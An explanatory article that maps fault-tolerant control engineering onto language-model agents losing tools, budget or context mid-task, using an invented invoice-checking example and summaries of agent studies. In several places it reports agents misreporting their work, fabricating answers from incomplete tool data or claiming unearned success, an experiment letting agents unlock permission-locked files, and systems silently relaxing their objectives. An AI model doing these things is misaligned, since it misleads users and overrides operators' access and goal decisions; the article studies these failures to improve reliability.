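# How AI agents should replan after losing tools, compute or context during a task

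## What an agent can lose during a task, and what its goal consists of

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions over many steps. Most agents today consist of a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the ordinary software around it. People use agents to fix bugs in large programs, research a market or check a company's accounts, and a single task can take hours.

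During a task that takes hours, an agent can lose things its plan relied on. A database becomes unavailable, someone lowers the spending limit, or the record of the work grows too long and the software cuts it down. The agent then has to replan, which means working out what to do next with what it still has. Often it can reach the same result another way. If it can't, someone has to decide whether a smaller result is acceptable or the agent should stop. Engineers deal with a version of this problem in aircraft and industrial plants. They call the field fault-tolerant control, and IEEE's *Fault Tolerant Control* describes its aim as keeping a system's performance acceptable when a component fails.

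### How a language-model agent works

A language model by itself turns text into text. It cannot edit a file or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. Those abilities come from the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its records and enforces its limits. A tool is any outside function the agent can call to observe or change something, such as a database query or a payment. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this arrangement as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

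*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that writes software on the user's own machine. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model responds with a message and no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

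The agent's closing message ends the loop, whether or not it is true. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) describes the resulting problem, in which an agent hits an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. Harnesses can include a separate check of the real state of the work, but the bare loop has none.

A model's context is the text it receives at a given step, which consists of the instructions, the request, and the earlier actions and their results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) observes that everything a language model does depends on this text. It defines a harness as a system outside the model designed to supply, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. Codex's harness resends the conversation with each call, so the model loses anything dropped from the text unless a tool can retrieve it.

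Context is also limited, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in one call, input and output combined. Anthropic reports that recall gets worse well before the window is full. Harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue.

The budget is what the agent may still use, in tokens, money, calls or time. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide for developers, describes a budget in tokens. The developer sets a total for the entire loop, and the model receives a running countdown. Tool results count against the total just as the model's own output does, so an agent can run down its budget by reading them. In the guide's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens for a security audit. It uses 15,000 on reasoning, two tool calls and the final report, and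 4,000 on reading the results of those calls, which leaves 81,000.

### Fault and failure

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in one part, from a failure, which is when the whole system doesn't do its job. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) puts a third term, error, between the two. A fault can lie dormant for a long time. When it becomes active, it causes an error, a part of the system's state that may later lead to a failure, though many errors never do.

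Suppose a defect in a flight-search tool makes it drop the last page of any long list of results. This fault is dormant while the lists are short. Once a long list comes back without its last page, the agent has the wrong information about which flights are available, which is an error. The error is harmless if the missing flights were all expensive. But if the cheapest flight was on that page and the agent books another one as the cheapest, the system has failed. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure partial when the system drops into a degraded mode but still delivers some of the services its users need.

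Verhaegen et al. (2010), writing about flight control, say the effects of a fault range from a small drop in efficiency to the failure of the entire system. In a closed loop, the controller measures the effect of each action and uses the measurement to choose the next one. Blanke, Frei and colleagues (2000) warn in *What is Fault-Tolerant Control?* that such a loop can amplify a fault, or compensate for it so well that nobody notices until failure is inevitable. An agent's loop is also closed, because every tool result goes into the text from which the model picks its next action. A wrong result early on can therefore affect hundreds of later steps.

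The losses described below are faults, and whether any of them becomes a failure depends on what the agent and the people in charge of it do next.

### Three kinds of loss

Machines act through actuators, such as motors and valves, and observe through sensors. An agent's tools divide in roughly the same way. An agent that can no longer make a payment or write to a file has lost an actuator, and one that can no longer query a database has lost a sensor. Many tools do both jobs. The shell in Codex, for example, runs commands on the user's computer that can read files and change them, so losing it would leave the agent unable to observe or act.

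An agent can lose a tool even when nothing has broken. Many tools reach the model through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and Bolin notes that these servers can change their list of tools during a conversation. A tool can also stay on the list but return incomplete data in the normal format, which is a silent fault because it produces no error message.

A language-model agent that loses compute is like a robot that has lost both battery charge and processing capacity, because the agent uses the same tokens to plan and to work. A delivery robot with a low battery can usually still calculate a shorter route, since the calculation uses little energy compared with driving. For the agent, a long search for the best new plan leaves fewer tokens for carrying it out.

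The budget may shrink because someone lowers it or because another fault uses it up. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to spending caps published by Anthropic, describes a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning. In a case like that, the loss of a tool has led to a loss of compute, and an operator who looks only at the bill will miss the tool failure that caused it.

The comparison with machines fits less well when an agent loses context. A controller needs a record of the present state and a record of the command. An autopilot, for example, needs an altitude reading to determine its position and the altitude the pilot set to have a target. The designer of a conventional controller can store the two separately, so that damage to one doesn't affect the other, but in a language-model agent they usually sit in the same text. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes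 the context as the agent's working state, a record of observations, constraints, partial progress and unresolved subgoals. Compaction can drop any of these without an error message. Unlike a damaged rudder, damaged context can therefore remove the destination itself, or a rule about how to get there, while every tool still works.

A loss of context can hide a loss of compute. Under Anthropic's token budgets, the server has no record of how many tokens the agent used before its harness compacted the conversation. Unless the developer passes on the number remaining, the countdown restarts from the full total, and the agent will plan as if it still had tokens it has already used.

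### An invented example: 1,200 invoices

This example and its numbers are invented. A company asks an agent to check 1,200 supplier invoices against the company's bank records and report every mismatch. The agent may not make any payments without approval. It has a budget of 6 million tokens, and a full check of one invoice uses 5,000 tokens, so the budget covers all 1,200 checks with nothing left over.

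The agent has checked 700 invoices and spent 3.5 million tokens. It has 500 invoices and 2.5 million tokens left when something goes wrong. There are three versions of what happens, and in each of them the agent suffers only one loss:

- The bank connection stops working. The agent still has its 2.5 million tokens and its full context, but it cannot look up the bank records for the remaining invoices.
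- The budget shrinks by 1.5 million tokens. The bank connection and the context are intact, and 1 million tokens remain for 500 invoices.
- The part of the context that holds the rule on payments disappears. The agent still has the bank connection, the tokens and the rest of its record, including the request to check the invoices.

### Four layers of a task

The "goal" the company has given the agent can mean at least four things here, and a loss does not affect them equally, so it isn't enough to say that the agent should stick to its goal.

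At the bottom is the plan with its actions: take the invoices in order, look up each payment, compare the amounts, write down any difference. Above it is the stated objective, the result that the company asked for, which is 1,200 invoices checked and every mismatch reported. Beside the objective stands a constraint on conduct, "pay nothing without approval". A constraint of this kind limits how the agent may pursue the objective and says nothing about what to achieve; an agent that did no work at all would satisfy it perfectly. (Blanke and colleagues use "constraint" for something else, the equations that describe how a machine behaves. Those are facts about the machine, and nobody can break them.)

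The purpose, the reason someone made the request, is above all of these. The company has not stated it. Presumably it wants to find money it paid by mistake, but it might equally be preparing for an audit, and the two purposes could favour different choices once a complete check is impossible. The gap between purpose and objective is an old problem in computing. Avižienis and colleagues count it as one of two ways a service can fail, in which the specification never adequately described what the system was for. The other is that the system departs from its specification.

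Existing harnesses keep some of these layers separate. According to Bolin, every item in a Codex prompt has a role that determines its weight. The rules on permissions, including when the agent must ask before running a command, are in a developer message. The request is in a user message, which ranks lower. The model has a dedicated tool for the plan and can use it to rewrite its list of steps as it works. The purpose has no separate item, so the model receives it only if somebody writes it into the request or the standing instructions.

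A rule can also exist outside the text. Macedo's definition of a harness requires at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model's obedience, such as a limit that ordinary code enforces. A constraint enforced this way would still apply if the sentence stating it were lost. Without such enforcement, the constraint applies only while the sentence remains and the model follows it.

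Any loss raises the question of which of the four layers may change and who decides. The answer is fairly easy for the plan, because a plan is a means and an agent that could not alter its own steps would be of little use. It is harder for the objective. Blanke and colleagues define a control problem so that the objective is one element and the structure and condition of the machine are others. A fault changes the machine, and the engineer first tries to reach the same objective with what remains, through accommodation or reconfiguration. Goal revision comes up only when both have failed, and Blanke and colleagues write that human operators are generally involved at that point.

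Makers of language-model agents have not settled whether the model or the user should decide what to change when a budget is too small, and two Anthropic features handle this differently. Anthropic's guide to token budgets warns that if a budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours, the model may decline the task, cut it down aggressively or stop early with a partial result. In each case the model changes the objective. With the spending cap that Avilla describes, the user decides. In his demonstration, an agent with web search has to write a market survey under a cap of ten cents. After eleven tool calls the cost has reached twelve cents, because the platform enforces the cap only between calls to the model, and the session pauses with its files and conversation intact. Avilla raises the cap to five dollars without changing the task, and the agent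 resumes work and finishes the survey for $1.83.

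## The order of responses taken from fault-tolerant control

In the scheme that Blanke and colleagues published in 2000, the engineer first tries changing how the machine uses its parts, then changing which parts it uses, and finally revising its goal. They designed the scheme for machines such as ships and satellites, but each response has a counterpart for a language-model agent.

### The four parts of a control problem

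Blanke and colleagues write a control problem as ⟨O, S, θ, U⟩:

- O is the objective, the result the machine should achieve.
- S is the structure, meaning the equations that describe how the parts of the machine affect one another.
- θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the numbers in those equations.
- U is the set of admissible control laws. A control law is a rule for choosing commands, usually from measurements, and it is admissible if the controller is able to carry it out.

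Solving the problem means finding a law in U that achieves O on the machine that S and θ describe. When several laws do so, the choice depends on a performance measure such as speed or energy use.

*Reconfigurability Analysis*, a textbook chapter by Blanke, Kinnaert and colleagues (2016), uses the example of a tank in a food factory. The objective is to fill the empty tank with a given mass of liquid as fast as possible, and the best control law is to run the pump at full power. In an invented case with 1,000 kilograms to deliver and a pump that moves 10 kilograms a second, filling takes 100 seconds. If a fault limits the pump to 5 kilograms a second, full power is still the best law, and the controller still achieves the objective but with worse performance, taking 200 seconds to fill the tank.

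But if the liquid had to be in the tank within 150 seconds, the damaged pump could not achieve the objective. So whether a slower result counts as lower performance or a missed goal depends on what the users wrote into O.

For the invoice agent, O is to check 1,200 invoices and report every mismatch. S covers the tools and the records each one can reach, and θ covers quantities such as the number of tokens one lookup uses. U contains the courses of action open to the agent. The rule against unapproved payments fits best in U because it constrains what the agent may do. An agent that searches for a new plan only within U will never find one that breaks the rule.

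### Three ways to respond

A fault changes the machine, so the old control law may no longer work. In accommodation, the controller keeps the same connections to the machine but adopts a law that suits its new condition, for example by running the damaged pump for longer. An agent accommodates a fault when it keeps a tool and uses it differently. It can search one day at a time with the flight-search tool that drops the last page of long lists, so that every list is short.

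In reconfiguration, the controller stops using the faulty part and looks for a combination of working parts that can still achieve O. Blanke and colleagues describe a ship that loses the sensor measuring the speed of its propeller shaft. They map the equations of the propulsion system and find two other ways for the controller to calculate the speed, one from the propeller's torque and one from its thrust. This is possible only if the remaining sensors still carry the information that the lost one supplied. Likewise, an agent that has lost a database can work around the loss only if its remaining tools can supply the same information.

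If neither accommodation nor reconfiguration has a solution, no combination of working parts can achieve O, so O has to change. Blanke and colleagues call this step "supervision". The system monitors whether it is achieving its objective and, if it can't, looks for a relaxed objective that the remaining parts can achieve. For example, a damaged aircraft might land at a nearer airport.

A system is recoverable from a fault if it can still achieve its original objective through accommodation or reconfiguration. It is weakly recoverable if it can achieve a relaxed objective.

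Two other terms describe how a designer promises a system will behave when something fails. A fail-operational system continues with the same objective and the same performance after any single failure, which usually requires duplicate hardware. A fail-safe system fails into a state that is safe in its context. Fault-tolerant control lies between them, since it tries to keep the system running but accepts some loss of performance. For the invoice agent, fail-operational would mean having a second, equally good bank connection. A fail-safe version would stop, which does little harm during a check but could do a great deal of harm during a batch of approved payments.

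### The scheme as an algorithm

Written as a procedure, with S′ and θ′ for the machine after the fault, the scheme looks like this:

1. Estimate S′ and θ′.
2. If a law in U achieves O on the machine as it now is, use that law (accommodation).
3. Otherwise, search the parts that still work. If some combination of them achieves O under a law in U, switch to it (reconfiguration).
4. Otherwise, look for relaxed objectives that some combination can achieve, and put the choice to the people in charge (goal revision).
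5. If there is no acceptable objective, or no time left to look for one, bring the system to a safe state (safe stop).

Blanke and colleagues treat a safe shutdown as one possible relaxed objective. This version lists it separately because they also require that the automatic part of the system always have it as a fallback.

In the invoice example, the agent loses the bank connection with 500 invoices and 2.5 million tokens left. Accommodation would mean using the same connection differently, perhaps by sending smaller requests or waiting before trying again. If the connection returns nothing no matter how the agent uses it, step 2 has no solution.

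Reconfiguration would mean getting the same records another way, perhaps from bank statements that the company keeps as files and the agent has permission to read. If the files cover all 500 payments and each check against them uses no more than 5,000 tokens, the fault is recoverable. But if each check uses 6,000 tokens, the agent runs out of tokens after 416 invoices, so the fault is not recoverable within the budget.

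Without usable statements, the system is at best weakly recoverable. One relaxed objective would be to report on the 700 checked invoices and list the 500 unchecked ones. Another would be to compare the 500 with the company's own payment ledger, although the ledger cannot prove that the money left the bank. If nobody accepts either objective, the agent puts its record in order and stops.

### Why the objective changes last

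Goal revision comes after the other responses because the objective belongs to the users. *Reconfigurability Analysis* argues that objectives define what the users expect of the system, so a fault should not change them. A broken pump, for example, is no evidence that the factory needs less liquid. Accommodation and reconfiguration change only the means, so the engineer can judge them by whether they achieve O. If the objective is relaxed, the engineer has to judge the new one by how much the users would value it.

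According to the chapter, an engineer who finds that O is impossible should also say what to do with the system now, which means finding new objectives worth having in the situation. Goal revision therefore combines a control problem with a decision problem. Engineers can calculate which lesser objectives are achievable, but not which one the users would prefer, so people generally take part when the decision has large consequences.

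Sometimes no objective is achievable. According to *Reconfigurability Analysis*, this can be a design error, or the designers may have accepted the risk because the event was unlikely or protection was too expensive. Designers can rule out such situations for a given class of faults with a fail-safe requirement, which means that it must always remain possible to stop the system.

Whether accommodation or reconfiguration comes first depends more on what the controller knows about the fault. Accommodation requires an estimate of how the fault has affected the faulty part, while reconfiguration requires only knowing which part is faulty, because the controller will stop using it. An agent that knows its bank tool is unreliable, but not which records are missing, can reasonably go straight to the statement files. If diagnosis shows that something is wrong but not where, a fallback mode is the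 only option in the chapter.

### Passive and active fault tolerance

The whole algorithm is active fault tolerance, in which the controller changes its control law after a fault. Passive fault tolerance uses a single law that achieves the objective both on the healthy machine and under every fault the designer has considered, so it needs no diagnosis. However, *Reconfigurability Analysis* states that such a law generally exists only when the performance required of the system is very low.

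For example, the invoice budget covers exactly 1,200 checks. If the agent's designer guards against budget cuts by always holding back a tenth, the agent can check only 1,080 invoices and misses its objective even when nothing goes wrong. An agent with an active design would plan to use the whole budget and change the plan only after a cut, but it has to notice the cut in time.

Some passive measures add almost no overhead. For example, ordinary code in the harness can enforce the payment rule, which works even if the agent never detects that the rule has dropped out of its context.

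### Language models that propose repairs for a plant

Classical controllers respond reliably to faults that engineers foresaw. For other faults, a chemical plant depends on operators who read the alarms, consult the plant's diagrams and procedures, and decide what to do. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, give part of this job to language models. Their system works in the following steps:

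1. Monitoring software detects a fault and passes on its type and location.
2. A language model chooses the operating state to aim for. Its prompt includes an extract from a database of the plant's parts, operating states and limits.
3. A language model turns that choice into commands for pumps and valves, or into new setpoints, the target values that the plant's ordinary controllers maintain.
4. A simulated copy of the plant, known as a digital twin, runs the commands with the fault present.
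5. Rule-based software checks the simulated result against the plant's limits and approves or rejects it.
6. After a rejection, the reason goes into the next prompt and the models try again. Once they reach a fixed limit on attempts or time, an engineered safety system takes over.

The group's earlier *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) already had a fallback of this kind.

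Vyas and colleagues tested the system on two simulated plants with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which they chose for speed and cost. One plant was a mixing unit with four tanks and two pumps, based on a real laboratory rig. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. (The published breakdown by fault covers only 50 runs per model, but it accounts for all nine failures.)

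GPT-4o-mini failed five times when the main pump was degraded and four times when a sensor was faulty. In the pump runs, it issued every command the plan required but also switched on the degraded pump, and 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. In the sensor runs, it unnecessarily reconfigured the plant, in Blanke's terms, by routing liquid through a bypass although the normal path still worked.

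The other plant was a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. The models had to choose new setpoints, with up to five retries, and Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the fallback took over, even if the plant kept running. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The models differed most when a cooling valve was stuck near its closed position. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all ten of these runs, after about two retries on average. GPT-4o-mini recovered in four, and never after its first proposal had failed. Feedback corrected occasional mistakes but did not make up for a model's failure to understand the fault, which is a good argument for limiting attempts.

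In one of the reactor faults, the system may also have changed its own goal. Deposits built up on the cooling surface, and the temperature rose past its normal safety threshold even with maximum cooling. The system recovered by reducing the flow of raw material, so the reactor produced less. This was accommodation if the objective was only safe and stable operation, but if the objective included a production rate, the system had adopted a relaxed objective without asking anyone. The checks that Vyas and colleagues list cover safety limits, recovery time and the quality of control, but not whether the plant's owners would accept the lost production.

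The setting was favourable because the models received the location of the fault and the digital twin could simulate only faults that someone had modelled beforehand. The tests therefore provide little evidence about novel faults. Average run times were between 33 and 52 seconds, too slow for a process that needs a response in milliseconds. The failure rates of two small models also do not predict those of larger ones.

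For other agents, the division of authority may matter more than the success rates. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model propose actions but never gives it the authority to carry them out. A separate validator has to accept each proposal first. This fits a warning from Blanke and colleagues that supervisory software can itself fail and improves reliability only if it is "absolutely trustworthy". A language model does not meet that standard, so the design relies on the validator and the fallback.

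The tutorial distinguishes two kinds of validator, symbolic checkers and simulations. A symbolic checker compares a proposal with a list of facts and rules, for example whether the named valve exists and whether the plant can move directly from its present state to the proposed one. This takes almost no time, so the model can have many attempts. But a proposed temperature can satisfy the rules even if the damaged cooling system will never reach it. A simulation can catch this problem, but each run takes time, so the number of attempts has to be small and the feedback specific. Useful feedback on a rejected proposal includes which limit was breached, by how much, and which part was responsible.

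Vyas and colleagues also describe cases where a language model is the wrong tool. If a table of rules already covers the faults, looking up the answer is enough, and if only a few faults are possible, engineers can program the responses in advance.

### Five levels of authority

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, classify agents into five cumulative levels by what they may change while running. They define agency as the authority to make such changes, and autonomy as the ability to act without outside intervention. A thermostat that always follows one fixed rule is fully autonomous but has no agency in their sense. The right-hand column of the table adds the nearest response in the scheme of Blanke and colleagues, a comparison that Eslami and Yu do not make.

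| Level | What the agent may change while running | Nearest response to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Passive fault tolerance |
| 2 | Its memory and the parameters of its controller | Accommodation |
| 3 | Its tool or strategy, chosen from a predefined set | Reconfiguration |
| 4 | How its tools and components fit together | Reconfiguration |
| 5 | Its goal and the design of its controller | Goal revision |

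In Eslami and Yu's equations, a Level 3 agent can also choose among goals fixed in advance. An agent that picks a lesser goal from an approved list therefore needs much less authority than one that writes its own.

Their main result is that each kind of change uses up some of the system's stability, its tendency to settle down after a disturbance. Suppose V measures how far the system is from where it should be. While one controller stays in charge, V shrinks at a rate γ, so after τ seconds it has fallen to e^(−γτ) of its earlier value. Each switch to another controller can multiply V by as much as ν, a number greater than 1. V is certain to fall over time only if the shrinking outweighs the jumps:

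ν · e^(−γτ) < 1, which means τ > (ln ν) / γ

Here τ is the average time between switches. In Eslami and Yu's simulated example, the formula gives a minimum τ of 1.30 seconds, and the simulation became unstable at about 1.2 seconds. Both controllers were stable on their own, and the instability came from switching between them too often. Delay reduces the effective value of γ, so a delay that halved it would double the minimum τ to 2.6 seconds. Adapting parameters and revising goals also reduce the effective value of γ. Eslami and Yu call the full condition a stability budget because all of these changes use up part of the same margin.

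This is a reason for an agent to be wary of constant replanning. If the bank connection keeps failing and coming back, the agent might switch repeatedly between it and the statement files. Each switch could look sensible at the time, but it uses tokens and may leave an invoice half checked. A harness could require the agent to stay with a replacement for a minimum period.

The formula cannot supply that period for a language-model agent. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the necessary bounds may be hard to verify when a language model makes the decisions, and their analysis sets the ambiguity of language to zero. A stable system can also settle on a goal that nobody wants. Eslami and Yu require new goals and designs to come from an admissible set, which somebody still has to define.

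### Where the comparison with control fails

The scheme moves from one response to the next when a problem has no solution. A controller with a good model of its plant may be able to prove this mathematically, for example by showing that no setting of the damaged pump fills the tank in 150 seconds. A language-model agent usually has no equations for its tools or for the organisations behind them. It can report that it found no other source of bank records, but this is weaker than a proof, because an employee might have the statements in a folder the agent never opened. If the agent stops searching too early, it will revise a goal it could have kept, but if it never accepts failure, it will use up its budget.

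Testing a plan in advance is also harder. Vyas and colleagues could run each proposal on a copy of the plant, but the invoice agent has no copy of the bank. It can try a replacement method on a few of the 700 invoices it has already checked and compare the results. This would reveal a plainly wrong method, but would not show that a method works for the remaining 500 invoices.

An agent's objective is also usually less precise than a controller's. In *Reconfigurability Analysis*, one objective is to keep the temperature of a tank within a stated distance of a reference value, which a controller can test at any moment. "Report every mismatch" does not specify whether a difference of one cent counts, or what to do when one payment covers two invoices. Without a precise O, the agent may lower its standard without noticing that it has changed the goal. For example, it might start ignoring small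 differences because the statement files round their amounts, and regard this as a change of method.

Losing context causes a deeper problem, because every branch of the algorithm checks what is achievable against O. Blanke and colleagues allow a fault to change S and θ, and *Reconfigurability Analysis* also allows it to change U, since the controller's own computer can fail. In both versions O changes only when someone revises it. A language-model agent that has lost O through compaction cannot make this comparison until it recovers the original instruction.

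The comparison holds best for agents that write software. A coding agent can try a change on a copy of the program, and automated tests give it something close to a measurable objective, although a program can pass every test and still not do what its users wanted.

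## Finding out what has failed and what still works

Before replanning, an agent needs to diagnose what has failed and what still works. Otherwise it may wrongly blame a tool and stop using it, or miss a fault and keep following a plan that no longer works.

### Detection, isolation and estimation

Engineers divide diagnosis into detection (whether something has gone wrong), isolation (which part is faulty) and estimation (how severe the fault is). Karsai (2002) puts these steps in that order, followed by the decision about how to reconfigure.

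A monitor detects faults by comparing what a system does with what a healthy system would do. The difference, called the residual, stays close to zero while nothing is wrong. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes software that calculates residuals from a machine's measurements and the commands it has received.

An agent can calculate a residual wherever its data has to add up. For a bank record:

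r = opening balance + sum of the listed transactions − closing balance

Suppose an account opens at $10,000, the listed transactions add up to −$3,000, and the account closes at $5,760. The residual r is then $1,240. The bank tool may have dropped a payment, or the agent may have copied the list badly. Comparing the agent's copy with the tool's original response would show which happened. If the tool is at fault, r also gives an estimate of the damage, because the missing transactions must add up to a net outflow of $1,240. However, r would stay at zero if the tool dropped only a $500 payment and a $500 refund.

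The guide calls isolation much harder than detection, because each part needs a separate decision. Even three suspect parts, each either working or faulty, allow seven combinations of faults.

An agent can reconfigure around a fault if it knows only where the fault is, but to accommodate the fault it needs an estimate of the damage. If it knows neither, it should fall back to a safe mode.

Staroswiecki's *On Reconfigurability with Respect to Actuator Failures* points out that estimating the damage to a faulty part relies on a model of how the part fails, and that real faults rarely fit such models. Even when engineers could estimate the damage, they may switch the part off because the result is more certain and easier for operators to understand. An agent faces a similar choice with the flight-search tool that drops the last page of long lists. It could ask the tool for short lists, but that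 works only if long lists are the tool's only problem, so another search tool is safer if the agent has one.

### Acting before the diagnosis is complete

In *A Model-Based Approach to Fault-Tolerant Control*, Niemann (2012) considers the time between a fault and its detection the most critical period, because the normal controller is still running a machine that the fault has changed. After detection, a safe-mode controller takes over until the fault has been isolated, which usually has no strict time limit. A more sensitive detector finds faults faster but also raises more false alarms.

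Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a general-purpose safe mode used on spacecraft built by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It turns off nonessential equipment, points the craft to keep it at a safe temperature, restores radio contact and cancels the commands in progress. People on the ground then work out what happened. An agent could do something similar by stopping every call that changes anything, saving its record and investigating only with read-only tools.

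NASA's design rules also require a safe state to last until operators are scheduled to contact the spacecraft. An agent that uses its last tokens on diagnosis does not meet this requirement, because it can no longer explain the problem to anyone.

Blanke and colleagues advise against locating a fault more precisely than is needed to stop its effects. The invoice agent doesn't need to know whether the bank's server or the network is down if it would use other records in either case. If time runs out while several explanations remain, Blanke and colleagues advise planning for the most severe one.

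### Four classes of tool fault

Two tests are enough to sort most tool faults. Does the fault produce an error message, and does it go away by itself?

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A request times out; a database is briefly locked | A tool no longer exists; a file is missing |
| Silent | A tool returns one out-of-date value | A tool drops the last page of every long list |

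An error message often suggests whether a fault is temporary, but whether the error repeats is better evidence. Morgan describes spacecraft monitors that count consecutive occurrences and respond only when the count exceeds a threshold, so they ignore brief disturbances. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested agents with temporary faults that cleared on half of all retries and permanent faults that never cleared. If both kinds were equally common, three failed retries would reduce the probability that a fault was temporary from 50% to 11%.

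Repeating a call doesn't reveal a permanent silent fault, because the tool returns the same wrong data each time. One way to find such a fault is to ask the tool a question the agent can already answer. Niemann describes a similar method for machines, called active fault diagnosis, in which the controller sends a small test signal designed to change the residual only if there is a fault.

The agent also has to find out when a silent fault began, because earlier results may be wrong too. Suppose the bank connection started returning wrong amounts somewhere in the first 700 invoices and has done so for every invoice since. With a reliable second source, the agent could recheck the middle invoice, discard the half that cannot contain the starting point, and repeat. It would find the first wrong invoice in about ten rechecks. This doesn't work for a fault that comes and goes, which requires a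 wider sample or a full recheck.

### A refused permission is a decision

"Permission denied" usually means that every part is working and the system is enforcing someone's decision that this account may not read the file, even though it looks like any other error message. In the notation of Blanke and colleagues, a refusal limits U, the set of actions the agent may take, whereas a broken tool changes S and θ, which describe the machine.

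The refusal could be a mistake, such as a setting that nobody updated. The agent can't tell from the message, and whoever could confirm the mistake could also correct it. An expired login is similarly ambiguous. In both cases the agent should report the refusal to someone with authority rather than try to fix the problem itself.

Tests of agents can blur this distinction. Kaynar and colleagues treat a locked file as a permanent fault and normally prevent agents from unlocking it. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Unlocking the file was harmless here because the lock was part of the experiment, but in a company the same command could override a decision about who may see the payroll.

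### How often agents notice a fault

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, separately measured whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. The study used 24 tasks from an established benchmark with simulated environments, including travel booking, share trading and file management. Some trials had no fault. In the others, Kraishan deliberately injected a single fault into the agent's tools, usually early in the task: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60%.

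The trials covered six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. One of each pair was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the 1,920 trials, leaving out those in which the fault never occurred.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a separate fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
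| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults with an error message but only 58.8% of the wrong values. The second figure overstates how many they detected, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. If they were just as likely to report a problem without having detected the error when a value was wrong, they detected about 44% of the wrong values: (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8).

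A language model judged whether an agent had noticed a fault, based on what the agent wrote next. The model was not told which trials had faults, and its judgments matched a human coder's in 85.9% of the cases both had coded.

The recovery rates in the last column should be compared with a fault-free baseline, not with 100%. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if the environment ended in exactly the same state as in a separate fault-free run by the same model on the same task. But language models choose their words partly at random, and even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The 59.6% recovery rate after a timeout is only 3.7 points below that baseline, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, even though agents nearly always noticed that the tool was missing.

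The 60.4% for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks because it measures only what agents did to the environment, not what they told the user. The invoice agent only reads bank records, so it could misreport every payment and still count as fully recovered.

Kraishan also tried telling two Claude models to check the result of every call. The models noticed 59.6% of wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. This tested only one instruction on one family of models, but it suggests that telling a model to be careful in general terms does little to help.

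### From incomplete data to a false answer

Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents told the user after a fault. They built 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, each with an alternative route to the right answer. They tested four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) with nine types of fault, in 2,100 runs. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known result. It marked answers that asserted a wrong or unsupported value as fabricated, and answers that gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable as honest failures.

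Correct answers ranged from 18.9% of runs for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4, and fabricated answers ranged from 25.9% to 5.5% for the same two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4, in 62.9% of runs, but fabricated answers in 19.0%. A model with a high success rate may therefore still fabricate answers when it fails.

| Type of fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
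|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or altered data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine types | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Answers classed as fabricated often contain nothing the agent invented. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. This misleads the user, as an invented figure would, but it needs a different remedy. Telling agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but didn't reduce it on incomplete data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

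In an experiment that varied only the tool's response, agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. This is the best evidence that the data itself causes fabrication. The broader claim that the type of fault matters more than the model has weaker support. Fault type explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variation had other causes.

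The 38.3% figure is probably too low for data that really is incomplete. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row to begin with.

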